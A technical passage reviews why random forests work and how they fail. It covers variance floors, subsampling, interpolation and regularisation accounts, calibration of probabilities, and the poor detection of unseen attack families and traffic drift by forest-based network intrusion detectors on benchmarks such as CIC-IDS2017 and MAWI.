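The second cause is that trees find similar splits independently. If password guessing really does produce short connections, two trees grown on different records will both place a threshold near 2 seconds, and x will fall in much the same region in both. O'Connell calls this alignment and considers it the more fundamental cause because it survives sample splitting, in which each tree chooses its thresholds using one part of its data and calculates its leaf predictions from another. Sample splitting reduces the reuse of labels, but every part of the data shares the same traffic pattern, so the trees still divide the records in similar ways.

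That argument needs a qualification, because two trees grown on entirely separate records have zero covariance in the formula given by *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Such trees may well put x in the same region, but the labels in their leaves come from different records, so their chance errors are independent and averaging cancels them. Sample splitting does not make trees this independent, because they all still draw on the same N records, and a record that supplies a leaf label in one tree can do the same in another. O'Connell's expression for alignment includes only records that both trees had a chance of drawing. Alignment is therefore better understood as amplifying the effect of reused records, because the more alike two trees are, the more often a record they share will end up in the same leaf as x in both. Trees grown on separate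 records can still share a bias, which averaging cannot remove.

Restricting the features available at each node makes the trees' predictions less correlated. If two trees each pick m of M features at random for a node, the two picks have m²/M features in common on average. With ten features, that is 0.1 for m = 1, 1.6 for m = 4 and 10 for m = 10. O'Connell measured the variance that remains however many trees are averaged. The simulations used 400 records, ten features and a numerical outcome, and compared three ways of sampling the records.

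| Records for each tree | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, without replacement | 0.046 | 0.168 | 0.204 |
| Bootstrap sample (about 63% distinct) | 0.071 | 0.285 | 0.321 |
| 80%, without replacement | 0.082 | 0.373 | 0.450 |

The floor is lowest when m is 1, but the error may not be, because those trees choose their split features at random and average over less relevant records, which can add bias. More data lowers the floor slowly. With bootstrap samples and m = 4, doubling the training set from 200 to 400 records lowered it only from 0.305 to 0.285.

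The variance floor, which remains however many trees the forest has, matters to anyone who reads a forest's output as a probability. For yes/no labels, with 400 records, m = 4 and bootstrap samples, the floor was 0.047 on average, or a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Redrawing the labels for the same 400 records would have moved the predicted probability by roughly that much. A second large forest grown on the original labels would give almost the same answer as the first, so agreement between the two is not evidence that they are right.

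The spread of the trees within one forest doesn't measure this uncertainty either, because its contribution to the variance of the average shrinks to nothing as B grows. To estimate the floor for yes/no labels, O'Connell draws new labels at random from the forest's own probabilities, grows two forests on each relabelled dataset, and measures how much the two forests' predictions vary together. In two simulated settings, 95% confidence intervals built from these estimates contained the true probability 94.9% and 95.0% of the time. Intervals from an established method, the infinitesimal jackknife, did so only 78.3% and 79.1% of the time, although O'Connell had to adapt it because it has no version for forests that predict probabilities. The new method takes a lot of computation, since each estimate in the main simulations required 300 extra forests, two for each of 150 relabelled datasets.

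### How many records each tree should see

O'Connell's table shows that the floor also depends on how many records each tree is trained on. Su and colleagues worked out this dependence for subsampling, in which each tree is trained on a share α of the records, drawn without replacement.

A single tree's variance can be split into parts according to how many records act together to produce each part. Fully grown trees have many joint effects, because a record's label may decide the prediction at x only if the sample leaves out the records closer to x. If each tree draws a fraction α of the records, averaging over all possible samples multiplies the variance from c records acting jointly by at most α^c. Two trees share such an effect only if the second has also drawn all c records, which happens with a probability of about α^c.

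With α = 0.632, about the share of distinct records in a bootstrap sample, the factor is 0.63 for one record, 0.40 for two and 0.01 for ten. With α = 0.2, it is 0.2 for one record and 0.04 for two. Since no factor exceeds α, the correlation between two trees cannot exceed α. Smaller samples thus lower the variance floor, but each tree learns from fewer records, which increases its bias.

The best share should therefore depend on the trees and on the noise in the labels. Su and colleagues tested this on nine public regression datasets with between 1,440 and 44,484 records. For trees at most three tests deep and the original labels, the best share was 0.60 to 0.65, close to the bootstrap's 0.632. When they used fully grown trees and added random noise to the labels, with a standard deviation 1.5 times the labels' own, the best share was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. It gave a lower squared error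 than a share of 0.632 on all nine datasets, by 2% to 21%. Random forests with similarly reduced bootstrap samples also improved, by up to 20%.

These results are for regression, with much more noise than a few mislabelled attacks would introduce. With deep trees, the search for the best share covered only 0.1 to 0.4, and no run used clean labels. Su and colleagues also explain why the usual share of 0.63 does well in practice. An effect that depends on a hundred records at once is multiplied by 0.63¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰, so even a moderate share almost eliminates it. A small, sensible change to the standard advice is to tune the sample size for each tree (`max_samples` in scikit-learn) when labels are unreliable. Smaller samples also improve the out-of-bag estimate, because more trees leave out each record and can vote on it.

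Another way to make the trees' samples differ is to treat the records unequally. Motivated by Breiman's bound, Le and Park (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Improving the Predictive Performance of Bootstrap Aggregating by Dirichlet Resampling*. The first gives the records random, unequal chances of being drawn for each tree, then resamples as usual. The second trains each tree on all the records but gives them random weights. A single setting controls how unequal the chances or weights are.

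Le and Park compared forests of 200 trees on 15 public classification datasets, with ten random splits into training and test data. The weighted version had a higher average accuracy than a standard forest on 14 of the 15, but always by less than one percentage point. The resampling version was less reliable. For example, its accuracy on a dataset of speech sounds was 90.1%, against 91.3% for the standard forest. Both comparisons are biased toward the new methods, because Le and Park report the best of ten settings for each dataset.

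The clearest gain was on a census dataset with 48,842 records, where both versions beat all four comparison methods. The weighted version did best there with extremely uneven weights. By the usual measure of effective sample size, each tree relied on the equivalent of about 500 of some 39,000 records. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that deep trees can do better with much smaller samples when the labels are hard to predict. A practical drawback of the weighted version is that every tree uses every record, leaving no out-of-bag records to test it on. For flow records, reducing the sample size is the simpler option to try first.

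## Other explanations for forests' accuracy, and when forests still overfit

The variance formula does not explain what happens to the wrong labels that fully grown trees have memorised, or why random feature choice helps much more on some datasets than on others. Statisticians have proposed four other explanations for forests' accuracy, which overlap and in places contradict each other.

### Fitting every record, wrong labels included

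A classifier interpolates if its prediction for every training record matches that record's label. Large forests usually come close. Each record is in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, and every fully grown tree that trained on it votes for its label, so the forest nearly always predicts that label. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) argues that forests do well because they interpolate and also average, although statisticians have long taken a perfect fit as a sign of overfitting.

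Wyner and colleagues argue that forests limit how far the damage from one wrong label can spread. Logistic regression separates two classes with a single straight boundary, and one wrong label can shift all of it. A deep tree gives the wrong label a small region of its own, without changing the predictions around it. Other trees, grown on other samples, draw that region differently or not at all, so the vote keeps only the part that most trees share. They call the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth".

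They tested this on 400 points spread evenly over a square, labelling 80 of them negative at random and the rest positive. Position doesn't help predict the label, so the best rule is to predict positive everywhere. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, predicted positive on 79% of the square. AdaBoost did so on 87% and a forest of 500 trees on 94%. With 20 features and 5,000 points, a fifth of them again labelled negative at random, the forest predicted positive for all but one of 10,000 new points.

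A pruned tree would beat the other methods on this test, since a single leaf gives the best rule. The second test therefore contained a real pattern, in which 90% of the points inside a circle belonged to one class and 90% of those outside it belonged to the other. The lowest possible error was 10%. The forest and AdaBoost reached about 13%, the pruned tree 18% and the nearest neighbour 20%. The pruned tree had too few splits to approximate the circle with anything closer than a rectangle.

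Wyner and colleagues extend this explanation to boosting. They split 1,000 rounds of AdaBoost into ten blocks of 100 and found that each block also fitted the training data perfectly on its own. On this view, a long boosting run averages interpolating classifiers, much as a forest does.

### What 5% wrong labels do

The usual evidence that forests tolerate wrong labels better than boosting is a test in which Breiman changed 5% of the training labels. The increases in error he reported are relative, such as 43.2% for AdaBoost and 1.8% for the forest on the breast cancer data. AdaBoost's error on those data was 3.2% in his main comparison, so its increase is only about 1.4 percentage points. On the sonar data, the forest's error fell by 6.6% after the labels were changed, which suggests that chance alone can produce differences of a few percent here. The error of a second type of forest, which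 splits on random combinations of features, rose by 11.1% on the breast cancer data.

Wyner and colleagues repeated the test on five datasets, three of which Breiman had also used. The table shows the rise in error in percentage points. Breiman's figures are approximate because they are calculated by applying his relative increases to the error rates in his main comparison.

| Dataset | AdaBoost (Breiman) | AdaBoost (Wyner and colleagues) | Forest (Breiman) | Forest (Wyner and colleagues) |
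|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.38 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Votes in Congress | 2.35 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 1.81 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The forest lost less than half a point on all three datasets in both studies. AdaBoost's weakness is less consistent. In the repeat, it lost less than the forest on three of the five datasets, and the forest had a clear advantage only on the votes dataset. The number of trees may explain part of the difference. Breiman's main comparison mostly used 50 trees for AdaBoost, whereas Wyner and colleagues recommend many rounds of deep trees and used 1,000 rounds in a similar test on speech sounds.

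Both studies altered labels at random, which is the easiest kind of label error for a forest to correct by voting. In network data, a bad labelling heuristic can mislabel a whole group of similar flows. Most trees would then train on many of the same wrong labels, and the vote could not correct them.

### Randomness as regularisation

In *Randomization as Regularization*, Mentch and Zhou (2019) doubt that interpolation explains much of forests' accuracy. In a forest of 100 trees, about one training record in 200 is in no more than half of the bootstrap samples, so the trees trained without it can outvote the others. The larger the training set, the less likely it is that a forest of fixed size fits every record. Forests that predict numbers do not interpolate at all, because each prediction averages over all the trees, including the 37% trained without that record. The interpolation explanation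 would also apply to bagging, so it cannot show what the random choice of features adds.

They argue that this choice regularises the forest, which means it keeps the model from following its training data too closely. They measure flexibility by degrees of freedom, the sum over the training records of the covariance between a record's label and the model's prediction for it, divided by the variance of the noise. A model that always predicts the average label has one degree of freedom, and a model that reproduces all N labels has N. In simulations with trees of many sizes, lowering m always lowered the degrees of freedom.

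The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler model that averages many linear regressions, each fit on a random m of M features. If the features are uncorrelated, each one gets its usual coefficient in the fraction m/M of regressions that include it and 0 in the rest, so its averaged coefficient is m/M times the usual one. With 3 of 10 features, every coefficient shrinks to 30% of its size. Ridge regression, a standard regularised method, shrinks coefficients in the same way through an explicit penalty.

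Shrinkage should help most when the data are noisy. Mentch and Zhou compared bagging with forests that considered a third of the features at each split, using simulated data whose signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true pattern divided by that of the noise) ranged from 0.05 to 6. The forests were more accurate at low ratios, but their lead shrank as the ratio rose, and bagging eventually overtook them. The best m, the number of features considered at each split, rose with the ratio. The true ratio is unknown for real data, so they added noise to the outcomes of 15 real regression datasets. Forests improved relative to bagging as the noise increased, apart from small temporary dips on two datasets.

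### Patterns that bagging misses

Liu and Mazumder (2024) argue in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* that forests often do well on clean data too, where they should help little if randomness only regularised. They take up a remark from the end of Breiman's 2001 paper that forests seem to "act to reduce bias" by a mechanism that was not obvious.

They first tested the degrees-of-freedom explanation by limiting the number of leaves in bagged trees until the ensemble had the same degrees of freedom as a random forest. The limited ensembles did no better than ordinary bagging at any noise level, while the forest did better than bagging on noisy data. Fewer degrees of freedom are therefore not enough to produce the forest's gain.

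Next they built a dataset with what they call a hidden pattern. The outcome rises steadily with one feature and drops by 1 when a second feature lies between 0.60 and 0.65. The drop affects only about 5% of the records, and a tree needs two splits in a row to isolate it. A greedy tree that can use both features keeps splitting on the first, which reduces error immediately, and reaches the second only in its lower levels, where each node holds few records. If each split may consider only one randomly chosen feature, half the splits have to use the second. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, the mean squared error on test data was 0.046 for bagging and 0.029 for the forest. In flow records, a tool that always sends packets of one size could leave a narrow band like this.

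Liu and Mazumder added two such bands to each of two smooth functions from Mentch and Zhou's simulations. With the bands, forests beat bagging at every noise level, and by a wider margin when the signal was stronger. At the highest signal-to-noise ratio, reducing m from all the features to a third of them lowered both bias and variance. This is consistent with the rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged, because a smaller m changes the trees themselves. Without the bands, or with heavy noise, a smaller m only raised the bias, as expected from Mentch and Zhou's account.

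The two accounts therefore conflict only over strong-signal data that contain narrow patterns. How common such data are outside simulations is an open question. Liu and Mazumder point to an older comparison in which forests beat bagging on datasets where both had an AUC between 0.74 and 0.94. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and an AUC of 0.74 does not suggest clean data. Their advice to tune m on held-out data is sound in either case. In their simulations, the m with the lowest bias rose as they added useless features, because a node that draws only useless features cannot make a useful split.

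### Forests as weighted averages of labels

The fourth account treats a tree's prediction as a weighted average of all the training labels, with a weight of zero for every record outside the leaf the input reaches. A forest's weights are the averages of its trees' weights. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, use these weights to measure how many records a prediction draws on. One divided by the sum of the squared weights gives the effective number of neighbours, which is 1 if one record has all the weight and k if k records share it equally.

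This example adapts theirs to two training flows. The attack lasts 1 second and has 10 packets, and the benign flow lasts 9 seconds and has 50. A test on either feature separates them, so the algorithm could use either one. Suppose tree A predicts an attack if the duration is under 5 seconds, and tree B if there are fewer than 30 packets.

| Flow | Duration (s) | Packets | Tree A | Tree B | Average | Effective neighbours |
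|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attack | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, benign | 9 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New, short with many packets | 2 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| New, very large | 600 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The trees agree on both training flows but disagree on the short flow with many packets, where the average lies halfway between their outputs. Each tree jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, while the average has an intermediate step where the training data do not determine the answer. This smoothing depends on the trees disagreeing, and they can agree even on flows far from the training data. The very large flow in the last row resembles neither training flow, yet both trees classify it as benign, so the forest does too, with full confidence.

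Curth and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data with 500 training records. Forests of fully grown trees, each trained on all the records, always had one effective neighbour at the training inputs. At new inputs, the number rose with more trees and with a smaller m. Decreasing m first lowered the test error and then raised it, just as a nearest-neighbour method improves and then worsens as it averages over more neighbours.

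Forests with restricted trees, which did not fit the training data perfectly, also smoothed more at new inputs than at training inputs, so this extra smoothing does not require interpolation. It does require randomness, because identical trees would never disagree. Curth and colleagues conclude that Wyner and colleagues describe a special case of Mentch and Zhou's regularisation. They also find Mentch and Zhou's account incomplete, because for a given m, a single tree and a forest of any size had the same degrees of freedom, although the forest predicted better. The effective number of neighbours does reflect that difference.

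The example also suggests that a forest can reduce bias in a second sense, by representing functions that a single tree cannot. If half of all short flows with many packets are attacks, the right estimate is 0.5, which neither tree can give but their average can. Averaging still leaves bias in the statistical sense unchanged. In the simulations, forests were more accurate than single trees on new inputs even when the labels contained no noise.

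### Two claims about overfitting

Breiman's paper contains two versions of the claim that forests do not overfit. The first is that they do not overfit as more trees are added. His convergence theorem supports this, as do simulations by Curth and colleagues, in which adding trees either lowered the test error or left it unchanged. The second is that forests always converge "so that overfitting is not a problem". Convergence does not rule out overfitting, because the error can settle above that of a simpler model.

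A forest's error can settle too high as trees are added, as in the square of random labels. The forest wrongly predicted negative on 6% of the area. New points anywhere in the square are positive 80% of the time, so the forest's error on new data is 0.94 × 20% + 0.06 × 80%, or 23.6%, while always predicting positive gives 20%. More trees would change little, because they all draw on the same 80 negative points that cause the wrong patches. Bagging on noisy data also settles at a higher error than a forest with a smaller m. Su and colleagues found that deep trees do better on much smaller samples when labels are noisy, so the standard forest's error had settled too high there as well.

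The number of trees is therefore the only setting that is safe to raise without limit. Leaf size, sample size and m all change the level at which the error settles. Out-of-bag error, unlike training error, can guide the choice of these three settings.

### Overfitted probabilities

Overfitting does more harm when people use a forest's output as a probability than when they use it only to classify. To classify a flow correctly, a forest only needs an estimate on the right side of 0.5. If the true probability of an attack is 0.7, an estimate of 0.99 still leads to the best possible decision, even though it is far too high. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) constructs a case in which a forest reaches the lowest possible error rate with extremely poor probabilities, but adds that forests' probabilities tend to be good in practice, perhaps after correction.

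Medical researchers ran into this problem when predicting the type of ovarian tumours. Their forest separated the types almost perfectly on its training data, but did no better than the best competing models on new patients. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, using three clinical datasets and a large simulation. On the clinical data, they compared a forest of 500 deep trees with logistic regression. Their score is the probability that, given one random patient from each outcome group, the model correctly identifies the patient from a given group.

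| Data | Chance level | Forest, training | Forest, test | Logistic regression, training | Logistic regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brain injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest won on the tumour data but lost on the other two datasets. Maps of its estimates showed narrow peaks of probability around individual training patients. These peaks merged into a plateau where many patients with the same outcome lay close together. Barreñada and colleagues think that isolated peaks usually do little harm, because a new patient seldom falls exactly on one.

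The simulation covered 192 combinations of data and settings, with 1,000 training sets for each. The test AUC was typically 0.025 below the best possible value, and at worst 0.13 below. The typical shortfall was 0.036 where the training AUC was at least 0.99, and 0.013 elsewhere. Leaves of at least 20 records generally gave a better test AUC than leaves of at least two. On the clinical data, tuning gave minimum leaf sizes of 8, 261 and 591 records, while common software lets trees grow until their leaves are pure.

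The forests' probabilities were also unreliable, and more data did not fix this. Barreñada and colleagues found that some forests gave probabilities that were too extreme on new cases, while others gave probabilities that were too cautious. Forests that were too cautious with 200 training records were even more so with 4,000. All the simulated outcomes followed a logistic model, in which probability changes smoothly with the features. Larger leaves suit such data, but may suit flow records less if the probability of an attack changes abruptly at certain feature values. Still, anyone who ranks alarms by a forest's probability has good reason to tune the leaf size, using a measure that penalises wrong probabilities as well as wrong classes.

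The other remedy is to fit a correction after training. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reviews these corrections and notes that single trees give unstable probability estimates when their leaves are small and extreme ones when their leaves are pure. Correcting each tree before averaging gave worse results than correcting the finished forest, and sometimes worse results than no correction. In one comparison it cites, out-of-bag records generally worked better than held-out records for fitting the correction, so no training data need to be set aside.

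## How forests fail on later traffic and new kinds of attack

Tuning leaf sizes and correcting probabilities on out-of-bag records prepares a forest only for more data of the same kind. Breiman's theorems have a similar limitation. The first guarantees that a forest's error converges as trees are added, whatever records it classifies, but the value it converges to depends on those records. If the traffic changes, that value changes, and adding trees only brings the error closer to the new value. The second theorem bounds the error only when the forest's strength is positive, meaning that the right class gets a larger share of the trees' votes on average than the most popular wrong class. If most trees classify a stream of unfamiliar attacks as benign, the strength is negative and the bound does not apply.

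Averaging doesn't help much here, because trees grown from the same records tend to make the same mistakes on traffic that doesn't resemble them.

### What happens to an unfamiliar flow

Trees cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. If the fastest flow in the training data carried 900 packets per second, no tree has a threshold above 900, because the algorithm places every threshold between two values that occur in the training data. A flow at 50,000 packets per second therefore gets the same result as one at 900 in every test of this feature. If their other features also match, the two flows reach the same leaf in every tree, and the forest gives them the same prediction with the same confidence. A logistic regression's score, by contrast, would keep rising or falling with the rate.

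The harm depends on which flows were at the edge of the training range. If the flows near 900 were floods, the forest will correctly flag a flood at 50,000, but if they were nightly backups, it will classify the same flood as a backup.

An attack can also be new without having extreme values. The five-tree forest built by hand earlier was trained only on password guessing and benign flows. A slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a server by holding connections open with hardly any traffic, might last 300 seconds and send 9 packets. All five trees classify it as benign. All five classify a flood of 5,000 packets in half a second as an attack, although the training data contained no floods. The trees disagreed only on the earlier flow of 1.2 seconds and 10 packets, which closely resembled the training data. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't show that a flow resembles the training data.

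A forest also cannot predict a class that was missing from its training data. A forest trained to name the type of attack therefore has zero recall on a new type, but one trained only to separate attacks from benign traffic can still classify a new attack correctly if the flow reaches leaves that hold other attacks. The tests below include both kinds of forest, which accounts for part of the difference between their results.

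### Why out-of-bag error gives no warning

Out-of-bag records come from the original collection, so the out-of-bag error cannot reflect later changes in the traffic. It can also be too low for the original traffic. Attack tools often open many connections in quick succession, which produces nearly identical flow records. If a tree's bootstrap sample leaves out one flow from a burst of ten such flows, the chance that it also leaves out the other nine is about 0.37⁹, or one in 8,000. The tree has therefore almost certainly trained on a near-copy of the record used to test it.

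Duplicate flows are common in the benchmarks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) cleaned a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of five days of traffic from a test network. Of 2.1 million usable flows, 384,746 (18%) were exact duplicates of another flow with the same label. Removing them still left near-duplicates from the same attack sessions, and a random split puts these in both the training and test sets. In this test the forest detected 100.0% of known attacks, which Zaro treats as a ceiling and as weak evidence of performance in the field.

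A fairer out-of-bag estimate would keep each session or day together, so that each tree trains on all of it or none of it. This would keep near-copies of a tree's training records out of the records used to test it, but the estimate would still not cover attacks that appeared after the recording ended.

### One dataset split in three ways

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) measured how much the choice of data split affects the results. It used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ten days of traffic from a cloud test network on which different attacks ran on different days. After cleaning, the dataset had 875,951 flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 for attacks. A forest of 300 trees with unlimited depth classified each flow. Every split used 60% of the flows for training, and the features and the forest's settings stayed the same.

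- The random split drew the training flows at random, keeping the class proportions.
- The split by time within each class trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the rest, so every class appeared on both sides.
- The single time cut trained on the earliest 60% of all flows and tested on everything later, whatever its class.

Putting the dates in order took care because the dataset writes the day before the month, and software that expects the month first would reduce the ten days to two.

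The table gives macro-F1 for the forest, a LightGBM gradient-boosting model and a small neural network. The last column gives the forest's calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy when predictions are grouped into bins by confidence.

| Split | Forest | LightGBM | Neural network | Forest's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.002 |
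| By time within each class | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.018 |
| Single time cut | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.734 |

The single time cut put seven attack families entirely in the test data, and the forest detected none of the attacks in those families. Its false positive rate was only 0.0011.

The forest correctly classified only benign flows, so its score of 0.021 is the average of an F1 of about 0.3 on that class and zeros on the others. The F1 on benign flows is low because about four in five of the flows that the forest classified as benign were attacks.

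*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* concludes that the missing attack families, not the passage of time alone, caused the collapse. In the split by time within each class, the forest lost only 0.02 of macro-F1 on later flows from classes it had trained on. The gap between the random split and the single cut was far too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.80. To check for errors in the procedure, the study shuffled the training labels, and the score fell to 0.065, about what guessing among 15 classes gives. That check would not detect near-duplicate flows on both sides of the random split, because shuffling the labels makes the copies useless too.

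The conclusion applies only to a short period. Each attack ran on particular days, so the early and late flows of a class usually came from the same tool on the same network, often within hours of each other. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that a forest gets worse over months on attacks it was trained on.

The zero recall was also unavoidable, because a forest cannot name a class that was missing from its training data. Recall would be zero even if the forest had labelled every unseen flood as another kind of flood and so alerted the operator. The reported scores imply that about a sixth of the test flows were benign, but the forest classified more than four fifths of all test flows as benign, so at most about a fifth of the attacks can have raised any alarm.

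### Leaving out one attack family at a time

Zaro tested the more practical question of whether a forest would raise any alarm at all. Each model only had to separate attacks from benign flows. Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the model, and measured how many flows of that family it flagged. Zaro set the alarm threshold so that 1% of a separate set of benign flows would raise a false alarm. Each result for CIC-IDS2017 is the average of five runs with different random samples. Zaro then repeated the test three times on a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table shows the percentage of flows detected in each left-out family.

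| Family left out | Forest, 2017 data | XGBoost, 2017 data | Forest, 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 44.5 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 100.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 83.3 |

The forest probably scores high on both kinds of denial of service because they are similar. When one is removed from the training data, the other remains, with much the same volume of traffic, so the removed kind's flow records largely resemble records the forest was trained on. Port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, have no similar family left in the training data, and the forest missed about half of them in both datasets.

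The forest's lead over XGBoost on the 2017 data is striking, given that both detected practically all known attacks. Random feature choice may be part of the reason. It makes some trees split on features that a boosted model would ignore, and one of those features may expose the new attack. The lead is smaller on the 2018 data, where XGBoost averaged 71.0%.

Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On the 2017 data, the forest detected 81% to 85% of the port scans in two runs and only 23% to 26% in the other three. The runs differed only in the random sample of flows and the random choices made during training. More trees would probably not help, because these differences seem to come from the part of the variance that averaging trees cannot remove. The figures for web attacks are even less reliable, because those for the 2017 data are based on only 32 test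 flows per run.

A false positive rate of 1% is also high. It is a thousand times the rate that Axelsson called for, and on a network with a million benign flows an hour it would produce 10,000 false alarms in that time. A stricter threshold would detect fewer attacks. The forest's AUC on left-out families was 0.963, so it ranked unseen attacks above most benign flows. But many of these attacks scored below the highest-scoring 1% of benign flows, so they raised no alarm.

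*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* trained models on the Monday to Thursday traffic of CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on Friday's traffic, in which the attacks were mostly floods and port scans. The best model, a forest, detected 28.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 0.0006, about a seventeenth of what Zaro allowed. Gradient boosting with the usual flow features detected only 8.2%, although its overall F1 of about 0.51 made its performance look less poor.

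The threshold probably isn't the only reason for the gap between these results. Friday's benign traffic was also new to the models, while Zaro's main test drew benign flows at random from all five days. When Zaro instead trained on the earliest 70% of each family and of the benign traffic, the forest's average detection of left-out families fell from 76.2% to 69.6%. The false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.6% because the threshold came from earlier benign flows.

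Zaro trained an isolation forest on benign traffic alone, so that every attack would be equally new to it. An isolation forest is a set of random trees that gives a high score to records that are easy to separate from the rest. At the same 1% false positive rate, it detected 10.5% of the attack flows on average. It found 61% of the port scans but almost no attacks from the other families. Benign traffic contains many odd flows, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to raise an alarm.

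### Confidence in wrong answers

Missed attacks would be less of a problem for an operator if the forest gave them uncertain scores, because analysts could then check the doubtful flows. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) tested whether forests do this, using two older benchmarks with official training and test files. The NSL-KDD test file contains attack types that are absent from its training file, while the two UNSW-NB15 files contain the same attack categories. Alalawi trained a forest of 100 trees, each at most 15 tests deep, on part of the training file, then measured its calibration error on another part of that file and on the official test file.

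| Benchmark | Attack types in the official test file | Error on held-out training data | Error on the official test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Some are new | 0.006 | 0.170 |
| UNSW-NB15 | All are familiar | 0.030 | 0.025 |

The forest's confidence was off by 17 percentage points on average on the test file with new attack types, but its calibration did not get worse on the file with familiar ones. The size of the shift does not explain this difference. Alalawi trained a second forest to tell training records from test records, and it reached an AUC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15, so both test files differ clearly from their training files. An operator who monitors how far traffic has moved could therefore raise alarms over harmless changes and have no good way to recognise harmful ones.

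Alalawi breaks down the NSL-KDD errors by category only for XGBoost, whose overall error on the test file was 0.206, somewhat higher than the forest's. The forest's errors may well follow the same pattern, but the XGBoost breakdown is not evidence that they do.

| Category | Calibration error (XGBoost) | Recall (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 0.203 | 97% |
| Denial of service | 0.065 | 83% |
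| Probing | 0.034 | 64% |
| Remote-to-local (an outsider gains access to a machine) | 0.116 | 8% |
| User-to-root (a user gains administrator rights) | 0.002 | 10% |

The largest error is in the normal class. XGBoost gave many attacks a high probability of being normal and missed nearly all the remote-to-local attacks. The small error for user-to-root attacks is misleading because only 67 of the 22,544 test records belong to this class. A model that gave every record a probability of zero for it would have an error of only 0.003. Calibration error for rare attacks therefore means little unless recall is also reported.

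Alalawi also removed one attack family at a time from UNSW-NB15, again with XGBoost. Detection stayed at 98% or higher for six of the seven families but fell from 90% to 40% for fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input to find faults. On average, the model gave fuzzers a 59% probability of being benign. Fuzzers were the family hardest to tell apart from benign traffic, though not the one most different from the other attacks. Alalawi does not call this resemblance the cause, because fuzzers were only modestly harder to separate from benign traffic than the other families and the analysis does not control for every other factor. The result still fits how trees work, since a new attack that resembles benign traffic ends up in benign leaves.

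The advice to correct a forest's probabilities with out-of-bag records has limits when the attacks are new. Alalawi fitted a standard correction on held-out records from the NSL-KDD training file, and the forest's error on the new attacks rose from 0.170 to 0.205. The forest was already well calibrated on familiar traffic, so a correction fitted to that traffic could not fix its probabilities on the new attacks. Using labelled records from the new traffic did reduce the error, but those records become available only after someone has recognised the new attacks.

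### Months and years of real traffic

All the datasets so far come from test networks, and most cover only a few days. Longer tests have relied on the MAWI archive, which holds a 15-minute recording per day from a link between Japan and the United States. In *BigFlow*, Viegas, Santin and colleagues (2019) trained a forest of 50 trees on the first week of January 2016 and ran it unchanged for the rest of the year. The share of attacks it detected was on average 10% lower than in January, and 23% lower in October, the worst month. Its accuracy on normal traffic hardly changed. A single decision tree's detection rate fell less, by 6% on average and 16.8% in October, so averaging did not protect the forest against the change in traffic.

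In *Toward Feasible Machine Learning Model Updates in Network-based Intrusion Detection*, Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin ran a similar test on traffic from 2014. They trained a forest of 100 trees on all of January's traffic. The share of attacks it missed had risen by 11% in February, and by November it missed 53% of attacks. False alarms again stayed roughly level. In both years, as under the single time cut, the forest failed by missing attacks.

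*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) has the longest gap between training and test traffic, with about three million flows sampled from each of January 2011, 2016 and 2021. Forests trained and tested on traffic from the same month reached an AUC of 0.90 or slightly more in all three months. On the 2021 traffic, a forest trained on 2011 traffic reached only 0.61, and one trained on 2016 traffic reached 0.55, which is close to guessing. (The paper's text gives the second training year as 2021, evidently a slip.) More recent training data did not help here, so the age of the data is a poor guide to how much performance a forest has lost.

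A neural network in the same study fell only from 0.89 to 0.79 when it trained on 2011 data. This suggests that forests may deteriorate more over time than some other models, but the study compared only two models on one pair of months. *MAWIFlow benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2026) later tested models on traffic from 2007 to 2024 and found that all of them got substantially worse on future years.

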